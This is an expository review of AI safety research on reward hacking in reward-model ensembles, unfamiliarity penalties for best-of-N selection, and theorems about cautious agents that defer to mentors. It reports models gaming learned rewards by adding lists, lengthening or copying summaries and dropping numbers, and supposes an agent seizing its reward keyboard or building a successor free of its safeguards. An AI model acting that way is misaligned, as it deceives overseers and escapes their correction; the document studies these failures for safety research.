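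Before Coste and colleagues ran their experiments, Gleave and Irving had found reasons to doubt the uncertainty estimates. They trained ensembles to predict which of two summaries people would prefer, starting every member from the same pretrained language model with a different random last layer. Gleave and Irving first used disagreement among the members to choose which pairs people should label next. With 4,096 labels, this was no better than choosing pairs at random.

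The labels could have been the problem, since people often disagree about summaries however much data there is. Gleave and Irving therefore replaced the human labelers with a reward model trained on all the data, whose exact probabilities they knew. They measured whether the ensemble's members disagreed most where its predictions were most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match in ranking. At best, disagreement explained about 13% of the variation in error.

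The ensemble's overall probabilities were nevertheless well calibrated. When it predicted a preference with 70% confidence, it was right about 70% of the time. Good calibration does not distinguish pairs on which people are evenly split from pairs that the ensemble has not learned to predict. Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble's members were too alike because they shared a pretrained model.

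Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and then training five reward models from each. The 25 reward models for a task had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time.

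Separate pretraining also made ensembles more useful. Eisenstein and colleagues used their largest reward models to pick the best of 64 summaries, then used an even larger reward model to compare the chosen summaries with ones from the original language model. The chosen summaries were rated better 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. These ensembles averaged their members' scores, which usually worked about as well as more cautious rules. Taking the minimum score was generally worse.

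Even the more varied ensembles did not prevent several kinds of reward hacking:

- When Eisenstein and colleagues tuned an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers that contained lists rose to about 50%. In the preference data, only about 8% of answers contained lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them.
- When they tuned a model to write good summaries, the summaries doubled in length and copied much more of the original text. People had preferred longer summaries only slightly.
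- When they tuned a model to write accurate summaries, it wrote shorter ones and left out numbers. A summary without numbers cannot get a number wrong.

These ensembles averaged their members' scores. A stricter rule for combining scores might have prevented some of the lists, because only three of the five members led to lists about 50% of the time when used alone. It would have helped less with the other two behaviors, because every member rewarded them.

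The results are less favourable to ensembles than those of Coste and colleagues, probably in part because of the labels. Coste and colleagues mislabelled pairs at random, but people's mistakes can follow a pattern. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project with 60,000 human comparisons in which the language model learned to copy the first sentences of each article. The project's researchers thought that labellers short of time had preferred copied sentences because they were easy to check. Additional reward models trained on those labels would probably have scored copying highly too.

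*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) tests simulated control tasks instead of language models, but it explicitly states the assumption behind such methods. They assume that the expected error in the reward never exceeds some increasing function of the measured uncertainty. If all the reward models share a preference for lists, this violates the assumption, because the error can be large while the uncertainty is small.

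### When more members help

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared errors reduce the value of an ensemble. Suppose that J reward models have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ. Averaging them reduces the error as much as averaging this number of independent models would:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.5, five reward models count as 1.7 independent models, and a hundred count as just under two. At that point, making the models less alike helps more than adding more of them.

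Disagreement among reward models cannot reveal an error they all share. If every model gives lists an undeserved extra point, the scores are exactly what they would be if lists really were worth one point more. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation based on the scores alone can distinguish the two cases. Detecting the error requires checking the responses against outside evidence, such as a known answer or a human judgement.

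They also bound how much harm searching through more responses can do. If the errors have no extreme tails, the best-of-K response is overrated on average by at most

b + √(2v · log K)

where b is a constant error for the prompt and v measures the spread of the ensemble's average error. Going from 10 to 10,000 responses doubles the second term. Averaging more reward models makes v smaller, but v cannot fall below the shared part of the error. Monteiro Paes and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for RLHF. They prove that a growing ensemble approaches the result of the true reward if its members' errors average out to zero, but that reward hacking persists if the members share errors.

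Afrin and Shihab also tested real reward models, and in one test, four of them had an effective number of about 1.5. That figure may be too low, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors relative to another learned model, whose own mistakes would look like errors shared by all four.

In another test, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. For 44 problems, at least one answer was correct. The best single reward model picked a correct answer for 9 problems, the average of five models for 12, and the minimum and the variance penalty for 13 each. These differences are too small to show that any rule beats the average. Across all possible ensembles, going from one model to five raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

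Averaging also accounted for most of the improvement in the botanical-garden experiment, where a robot had to decide whether to water unfamiliar plants. In both cases, the extra benefit of pessimism was smaller or harder to detect.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Training several reward models is expensive, and their agreement can be misleading. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use one reward model and a second network that measures how unfamiliar a response is. The idea comes from exploration methods such as random network distillation, which use a network's prediction error as a bonus. Yu, Wu and Block turn this bonus into a penalty and apply it to best-of-N selection:

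cautious score = r(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

T is the list of numbers that the tenth layer of the reward model produces for a prompt and response. P is a smaller network that learns to predict this list, and its errors should be larger on unfamiliar responses.

They trained P on responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, to problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions. Training used up to 5,000 examples and no human labels. They then tested the method on new GSM8K problems, on the harder maths problems in MATH-500 and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult, mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks. P was not trained on either of the last two.

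The system chose from up to 512 responses per problem. The percentages of correct answers, at the best number of responses and at 512, were:

| Test | Reward model alone, best / at 512 | Reward and penalty, best / at 512 | Penalty alone, best / at 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 / 71.5 | 82.6 / 81.1 | 81.3 / 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 13.6 / 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 / 1.7 | 18.5 / 11.0 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

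On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the drop from searching through more responses. On BIG-Bench Hard, the reward model became almost useless at 512 responses, and adding the penalty recovered only part of the loss. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar response worked best on both harder tests. This is a good result for the penalty, but it also means the combined method kept relying on a reward model that had stopped working.

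The choice of prediction target also affects accuracy. When Yu, Wu and Block used the output of a random network as the target instead of the reward model's features, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 responses was at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for their method in the same set of tests. A more powerful predictor P was slightly less accurate on GSM8K, scoring between 78.4% and 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for simpler versions. It predicted the features more accurately, probably including those of strange responses, so its prediction errors were less useful for detecting such responses.

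Yu, Wu and Block's examples suggest that some of the improvement comes from penalizing badly formatted answers. The prompt told the language model to put its final answer after a particular marker. One wrong response that ignored this instruction had the highest reward out of 1,000, but the penalty moved it to 996th. A correct response in the right format rose from 976th to first. The paper compares the method with other ways of sampling, but not with a rule that rejects badly formatted answers. Someone would have to supply that rule, but it would take only one line to write, so it would be useful to know how much of the improvement it could achieve.

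### Choices that people still make

None of these methods needs a list of forbidden responses. The GSM8K system had no rule against long, confident, badly formatted answers. An ensemble can likewise penalise an invented source without a rule about sources, if its members disagree on how to score it. People still have to supply the preferences, the penalty weight and the examples of familiar responses.

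The penalty weight, λ, had a large effect on accuracy. In their tests, Yu, Wu and Block apparently used it to mix the two scores, from 0 for the reward alone to 1 for the penalty alone. On GSM8K with 512 responses, accuracy was 72.5% at a weight of 0.2 and 81.0% at 0.8. Their appendix gives both 0.2 and 0.8 as the weight for the main experiments, but the main results match 0.8. They compared the weights using problems with known answers, which a developer whose users ask for advice or essays doesn't have. The best weight for those requests is also likely to be different, because the reward model's reliability varies between tasks.

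The reference responses also determine what counts as familiar. Yu, Wu and Block used the language model's own responses without checking whether they were correct. This saves a lot of work, but a mistake that the language model makes often will look familiar and receive little penalty. The method therefore protects better against unusual errors in the reward model than against common errors in the language model.

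A penalty on unfamiliarity can also reject a response that is unusual because it is better. For example, a response might solve a maths problem with a short argument that appears nowhere in the reference data. P would probably predict its features badly, so a more ordinary response could score higher. An ensemble would penalise the short argument only if its members disagreed about it, so it may make this mistake less often, but it takes more compute.

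Yu, Wu and Block prove that their method improves on ordinary best-of-N in a simplified setting. They divide the features of a response into familiar ones, which the reward model judges exactly right, and unfamiliar ones, which have no effect on true quality. If both kinds contribute equally to the variation in the learned score, ordinary best-of-N loses about 29% of the achievable reward. With the penalty, the share lost approaches zero as the number of responses grows. The proof assumes that unfamiliar features never make a response better, so it doesn't cover cases where ignoring them would lose reward.

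The experiments cannot fully measure this loss either, because each problem has one correct answer and the system needs only one ordinary way to reach it. The loss could be larger in creative writing or research, where people may want a response because it is new.

Best-of-N selection also has no equivalent of asking for help. If all 512 responses are bad, the system returns the one with the highest cautious score. A developer could have it pass the question to a person when every penalty exceeds a threshold, but would then have to set the threshold.

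## What has been proved about agents that face unknown dangers

A developer can choose whether a language model passes hard questions to a person, but mathematical results suggest that an agent whose mistakes can be permanent needs some kind of outside help. An agent that can learn about dangers only from its own experience has to encounter each one at least once. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that an untried action might turn out wonderfully or disastrously, and that the agent cannot tell which beforehand.

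Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that no single mistake does too much harm. Its algorithms try everything and aim for a low average regret, where regret is the gap between the agent's performance and that of a reference policy. Low average regret does little to ensure safety if mistakes are fatal. A car with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster at each step has only a 0.0045% chance of surviving 10,000 steps.

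### An agent with a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore measure the chance of surviving the whole run. At each step the agent sees a situation x and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the chance of surviving all T steps is the product of the payoffs:

regret = ∏ μ(mentor's actions) − ∏ μ(agent's actions)

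The agent never sees these payoffs, because people observe whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. As T grows, a good algorithm should bring the regret towards zero and ask the mentor on a shrinking share of the steps.

The agent can learn from an answer only if it can apply it elsewhere, so the paper assumes "local generalisation", meaning that advice for one situation stays nearly right in similar ones. In situation x, following the mentor's advice for x′ instead of its advice for x changes the chance of survival by at most L times the distance between x and x′. If L is 1 and the distance is 0.01, using the old advice lowers the chance of survival by at most one percentage point.

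Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that worst-case regret approaches 1 for any algorithm that asks the mentor for help in a share of steps that shrinks toward zero. In those worst cases, the agent is almost certain not to survive, even though the mentor is certain to.

The proof uses a world with too many separate facts to learn. Suppose situations are numbers from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections, and a coin toss decides which of two actions is right in each section. The right action carries no risk. The wrong one is safe at the edges of the section and most dangerous in the middle, where L = 1 allows a risk of one in 20,000. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the agent can't use an answer about one section to infer the right action in the next.

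If the agent takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections remain unexplored. It has to guess in those sections, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, and each wrong action carries an average risk of one in 40,000. Its chance of surviving is about one in 77,000.

The number of sections has to be chosen carefully. With a million sections, local generalisation would make each wrong action so mild that the agent would survive about 88% of the time. In the proof, the number of sections grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of steps.

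### Mentors whose behaviour can be learned

A real driver's behaviour is presumably more regular than 10,000 coin tosses. The positive result of Plaut and colleagues applies when the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. In one version, the class must have a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of situations on which its policies can produce every combination of two actions. "Brake below some temperature" has a VC dimension of 1, because no such policy brakes at the warmer of two temperatures but not at the colder. This version also requires that the environment not concentrate too narrowly on particular situations. That requirement can be dropped if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of complexity.

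The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight. It queries the mentor at random moments and lowers the weight of policies that would have acted differently from the mentor. To choose an action, it picks a policy at random according to the weights. It takes that policy's action only if the mentor has recommended the same action in a sufficiently similar situation, and otherwise queries the mentor.

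The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be. For example, with L = 1 and a maximum distance of 0.01, five mistakes reduce the agent's chance of survival by at most about 5%. The algorithm uses a smaller maximum distance for longer runs, so the total risk falls even though the agent has more opportunities for mistakes. If n numbers describe a situation, the regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

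The algorithm requires no list of dangers and not even the value of L, but it does require the class of policies and a mentor who is almost always safe. If no such mentor exists for some application, Plaut and colleagues write, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether".

### When mistakes change what happens next

A car can easily avoid catastrophe by staying in the garage, but then it doesn't take its owner anywhere. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must earn reward in a world where some actions are irreversible. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which the agent must choose between an action that leads to high reward forever and one that leads to low reward forever, without being told which is which.

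Earlier guarantees often dealt with this by resetting the agent or assuming it could recover from any state. Others compared the agent with a good policy that starts from the agent's current state. By that standard, an agent in Hell is successful, since no policy could do better from there. The 2025 paper instead compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place but then acts independently, so all the reward the mentor earns in Heaven counts against an agent that ends up in Hell.

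The proof reuses the result about catastrophe. If the agent's actions rarely have different consequences from the mentor's, it will tend to reach the same kinds of states and earn similar rewards. Any algorithm that keeps total regret about catastrophe below R in every environment that satisfies the assumptions loses at most (T + 1) × R in reward over T steps. If R is 0.001 over 10,000 steps, the agent loses at most about 10 points out of a possible 10,000.

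With the algorithm in the paper, both the lost reward and the number of questions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The agent therefore becomes self-sufficient eventually, but "eventually" can be a very long time. Ignoring constants, these are the numbers of steps before it asks only 1% of the time:

| Numbers that describe a situation | Steps | Time at ten decisions a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁸ | 4 months |
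| 2 | 10¹² | 3,000 years |
| 10 | 10⁴⁴ | Far longer than the age of the universe |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds barely improve on constant supervision when n is large, because the agent has to ask questions across the whole space. They suggest that an initial set of recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

The algorithm also relies on perfect measurements of similarity. In their example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a suitable measure would have to treat the two spots as very different. They compare this requirement to needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Nobody has such a detector, and no method in YRC-Bench was reliably good at deciding when to ask for help.

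These agents do not use rewards and only learn what the mentor would do, so the theorems give no reason to expect them to do better than the mentor. An agent meant to surpass its mentor needs some other way to judge whether a new plan is safe.

### The worst case among probable worlds

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that assigns probabilities to a countable set of world-models. Each model is a hypothesis about the observations and rewards that follow any sequence of actions. The agent updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule, then lists the models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across the listed models.

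Suppose the agent has four models and is considering a shortcut:

| Model | Probability | Value of familiar road | Value of shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

At β = 0.8, the list contains only models 1 and 2, and the agent takes the shortcut. At β = 0.95, the list also contains model 3. The worst case is then 0.2 for the shortcut and 0.6 for the familiar road, so the agent stays on the familiar road.

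An agent this cautious would explore very little, so it sometimes defers to a mentor. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, the mentor chooses the action. For example, if the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the agent defers 20% of the time when the mentor's value is 0.4 higher than its own. The agent also defers whenever its own worst-case value is zero.

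Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually has at least as much value as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor approaches zero. They give no rate for either result. They also compare the policies from wherever the agent has ended up, the standard that the "Heaven or Hell" example calls into question.

The agent can do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that earns a reward of 1 and another that earns 0.5. The agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

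### Events that have never happened

Their main safety result concerns unprecedented events. Let E be any event that a program could recognise from the record of actions, observations and rewards, such as the car entering water. The probability that the agent, acting without the mentor, is ever the first to cause E is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true environment, and c is the prior probability of a "doomed copy" divided by w. The doomed copy behaves exactly like the true environment until E happens, then gives zero reward forever.

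Until E happens, the doomed copy predicts everything as well as the true environment does, so its probability remains c times that of the true environment. If β is close enough to 1, the agent's list includes the copy, and every plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore prefers any plan with a positive worst-case value and defers to the mentor if there is none. Cohen and Hutter use the phrase "pessimists respect precedent" to summarise this result.

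Nobody has to describe E to the agent or even think of it. The mentor does not have to recognise catastrophes either, as long as their own actions never cause one. The theorem assumes that the true environment and its doomed copies are among the agent's models. To ensure this, Cohen and Hutter include every world-model that a program can compute within certain limits on time and memory. The real rewards must also stay above zero, so that zero is always worse than anything the agent has experienced.

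The required pessimism can be extreme. Suppose w is 1% and a doomed copy takes 20 more bits to describe than the truth, with each bit halving its prior probability. β would then have to be about 0.9999999999 to keep the risk of causing E below 1%. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under the mentor's control could raise w considerably.

In practice nobody can run this agent on an interesting problem, because it has to compare a vast number of programs with everything that has happened so far and then plan against every program on its list. Cohen and Hutter's planning algorithm checks every possible future up to a horizon. With two actions, two possible rewards, a single observation and γ = 0.99, an accuracy of 1% requires a horizon of 459 steps, which gives about 10²⁷⁶ futures. They present the agent as an ideal that might inspire practical approximations.

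Cohen and Hutter also suggest, more tentatively, that pessimism could discourage reward hacking. Suppose that people type in the agent's reward on a keyboard. Under one model that fits the data, the reward is whatever number is typed, and under another it is how satisfied the people are. An ordinary Bayesian agent might gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent with both models on its list would value that plan at no more than its value under the satisfaction model, which is presumably very low. Cohen and Hutter call the argument informal and do not claim that it settles the matter.

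### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that is cautious without a worst-case calculation. The agent maximises its average expected reward, but it believes that rewards could fall as low as −L, even though every reward it receives lies between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore has little to gain from a new plan and much to lose.

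If a new plan promises 1 at every step but has a probability p of leading to −L forever, its value is

1 − (L + 1) · p

With L = 100, the agent would make these choices:

| Chance of disaster | Value of new plan | Choice if a familiar plan is worth 0.9 | Choice if there is no other plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.95 | New plan | New plan |
| 0.1% | 0.90 (just below 0.9) | Familiar plan | New plan |
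| 1% | −0.01 | Familiar plan | New plan |
| 2% | −1.02 | Familiar plan | Mentor takes over |

If the agent believed that rewards could fall no lower than 0, it would accept the new plan at any risk below 10%. With L = 100, it rejects the plan once the risk exceeds about 0.1%. In the last column, the value of the agent's best plan has fallen to −1 or lower, so a mentor takes over until the value recovers.

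A mentor also takes over for periods that begin at random, so that the agent can learn from mentors' strategies. A period begins at step t with probability t^(−1/3), and the periods slowly become longer. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, for any small ε, the number of steps among the first T at which the best mentor would do better than the agent by ε or more grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε). The result covers every mentor that the agent consults with a reasonable probability. As in the earlier paper, the comparison starts from the agent's current situation.

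The share of time under a mentor's control approaches zero slowly. With γ = 0.99, the schedule in the theorem gives a 1% chance at the millionth step of starting a mentor-controlled period of about 230 steps, so a mentor is in control roughly 70% of the time around then. This share takes about 10¹⁴ steps to fall to 1%.

The expected number of handovers for safety has a fixed limit, however long the agent runs:

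L / (1 − γ) · ln(1/w)

where w is again the prior probability of the true environment. With L = 100, γ = 0.99 and a true environment that takes 100 bits to describe, the limit is about 690,000 steps.

For the safety result, the agent's belief must be a universal prior, which includes every environment that a computer program can simulate and gives more weight to shorter programs. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event E. If

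L ≥ 2^(K + C)

for a certain constant C, the agent will never cause E before a mentor does. The reason is similar to that for the doomed copies. Among all the programs are some that behave like the real world until E happens and then give −L forever. The easier E is to describe, the more weight these programs have, and a large enough L makes even a small weight decisive.

This bound is simpler than Cohen and Hutter's because it does not depend on how complicated the true environment is. However, the required L doubles with each additional bit in the program needed to recognise an event. Even if C were zero, L = 100 would cover only events that a six-bit program can recognise. Recognising a flooded road from camera images surely takes far more. At 1,000 bits, L would have to be about 10³⁰¹, and the limit on handovers would be too large to be useful. A practical system might be cautious about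 floods at a much lower L, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

The caution also wears off. The agent may start to cause E itself once mentors have caused it often enough without bad results, and the number of times this takes grows almost in proportion to L. This is useful if E is driving on snow and the mentors handle it well, but less useful if the harm takes years to appear.

Ebtekar and Cohen state several limitations. No computer can run the agent exactly, and they have not tested an approximation. The agent treats good novelties like bad ones, so it may never achieve a result that no mentor can reach. The mentors must never cause the catastrophe themselves, even when they take over a situation that others have created. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

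### Rewards that stay hidden

The agents in these proofs either see their rewards or rely entirely on a mentor. The algorithm in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* has no mentor and may never see some of its rewards. In one example, going right leads to a snake and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest, but the agent can never observe which. The policy that does best in the worst case is to take the gold, even if the chest is on the left.

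Before the agent stops trying to observe a reward, it has to determine whether it can never see that reward or just hasn't seen it yet. It therefore spends some episodes trying to observe missing rewards. In the others, it tries to earn as much as possible while assuming that every unseen reward has the lowest possible value. After n failed attempts to see a reward, it assumes that the chance of seeing it is at most 1 − e^(−b/n), where b is a parameter. With b = 3, this upper bound is 26% after ten attempts and 0.3% after a thousand.

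The paper proves a limit on the number of steps at which the agent's policy is noticeably worse than the policy with the best worst-case performance. The limit is inversely proportional to the smallest nonzero probability of seeing a reward. If that probability is 5%, the limit is 20 times as high as it would be at 100%.

In a test on a small grid, some squares carried a hidden penalty of 10. The algorithm learned to avoid them and reach the treasure, while an earlier algorithm kept visiting them. The algorithm did better than the earlier one on 43 of 48 benchmarks and about equally well on the other five.

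This guarantee applies to the policy that the agent ends up with and does not protect it while it learns. The agent walks onto the penalty squares repeatedly before it concludes that their rewards are invisible. Its designers also tell it the lowest possible reward, and it counts visits to each state, so it works only when there are few enough states to count. It does not generalise between states. In the room where the plant-watering robot could not see its rewards on the right, this algorithm would have spared the cacti, but it would probably have avoided the ordinary plants there too.

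### What replaces the list of dangers

None of these agents needs a list of dangers, but the theorems make other assumptions. Plaut and colleagues assume a safe mentor and a known class of policies. Cohen and Hutter, and later Ebtekar and Cohen, assume a safe mentor and a prior that contains the truth. Like the k-of-N bound, their performance results depend on the agent's belief being good.

Plaut and colleagues avoided Bayesian methods because the calculations become infeasible when the set of possible environments is large enough to include the real one. A finite set keeps them feasible but is unlikely to include the real environment. Their method needs only distances between situations, although a good measure of distance may be as hard to find as a suitable set of environments.

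A mentor is easier to supply than a complete set of rules. An experienced driver can handle snow without being able to write down everything they know about it. But the mentor must be safe in the situations where the agent asks for help, which are by design unusual. A driver who has never seen a flood may steer into it, and the agent will follow. In the mathematical models, the mentor can also act immediately, whereas a person who has not been watching the road needs time to understand what is happening.

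A mentor still supplies knowledge about danger, but only on request and one action at a time. Designers no longer have to foresee the hazards, but they do have to find a mentor who can handle them.

### Is a universal prior learned or supplied?

The universal prior is hard to classify as either learned or supplied. It can count as learned because nobody designs it for a particular task. The same prior would serve a car, a surgical robot or a trading program, and it contains nothing specific to snow. The agent narrows it down using its own data and Bayes' rule, a generic method.

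The caution can also count as supplied, because it comes from a part of the belief that data do not change. The true environment and its doomed copy make the same predictions until the event happens, so their relative probability stays where the prior put it, even after a million miles on dry roads. Designers also choose the value of L and the programming language that determines which descriptions are short. In a language with a one-word command for snow, worlds where snow is deadly would have more weight. The constant C in the golden-handcuffs theorem absorbs the choice of language, but that choice could matter a great deal for a real agent. Ebtekar and Cohen note that whether a related Bayesian agent avoids traps or walks into them depends on its prior.

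The second reading would exclude too much if applied consistently. An ensemble trained on dry roads has no data about snow either, so its members' disagreement about snow also comes from its implicit prior. If a belief counted as learned only when its caution about snow came from data about snow, no agent could have a learned belief about anything unfamiliar.

It is more useful to ask whether designers need to know about the danger when they set up the belief. They don't with a universal prior, so in terms of their workload the prior counts as a learned belief. It would become a supplied belief if they chose the prior's programming language to make snow easy to describe.
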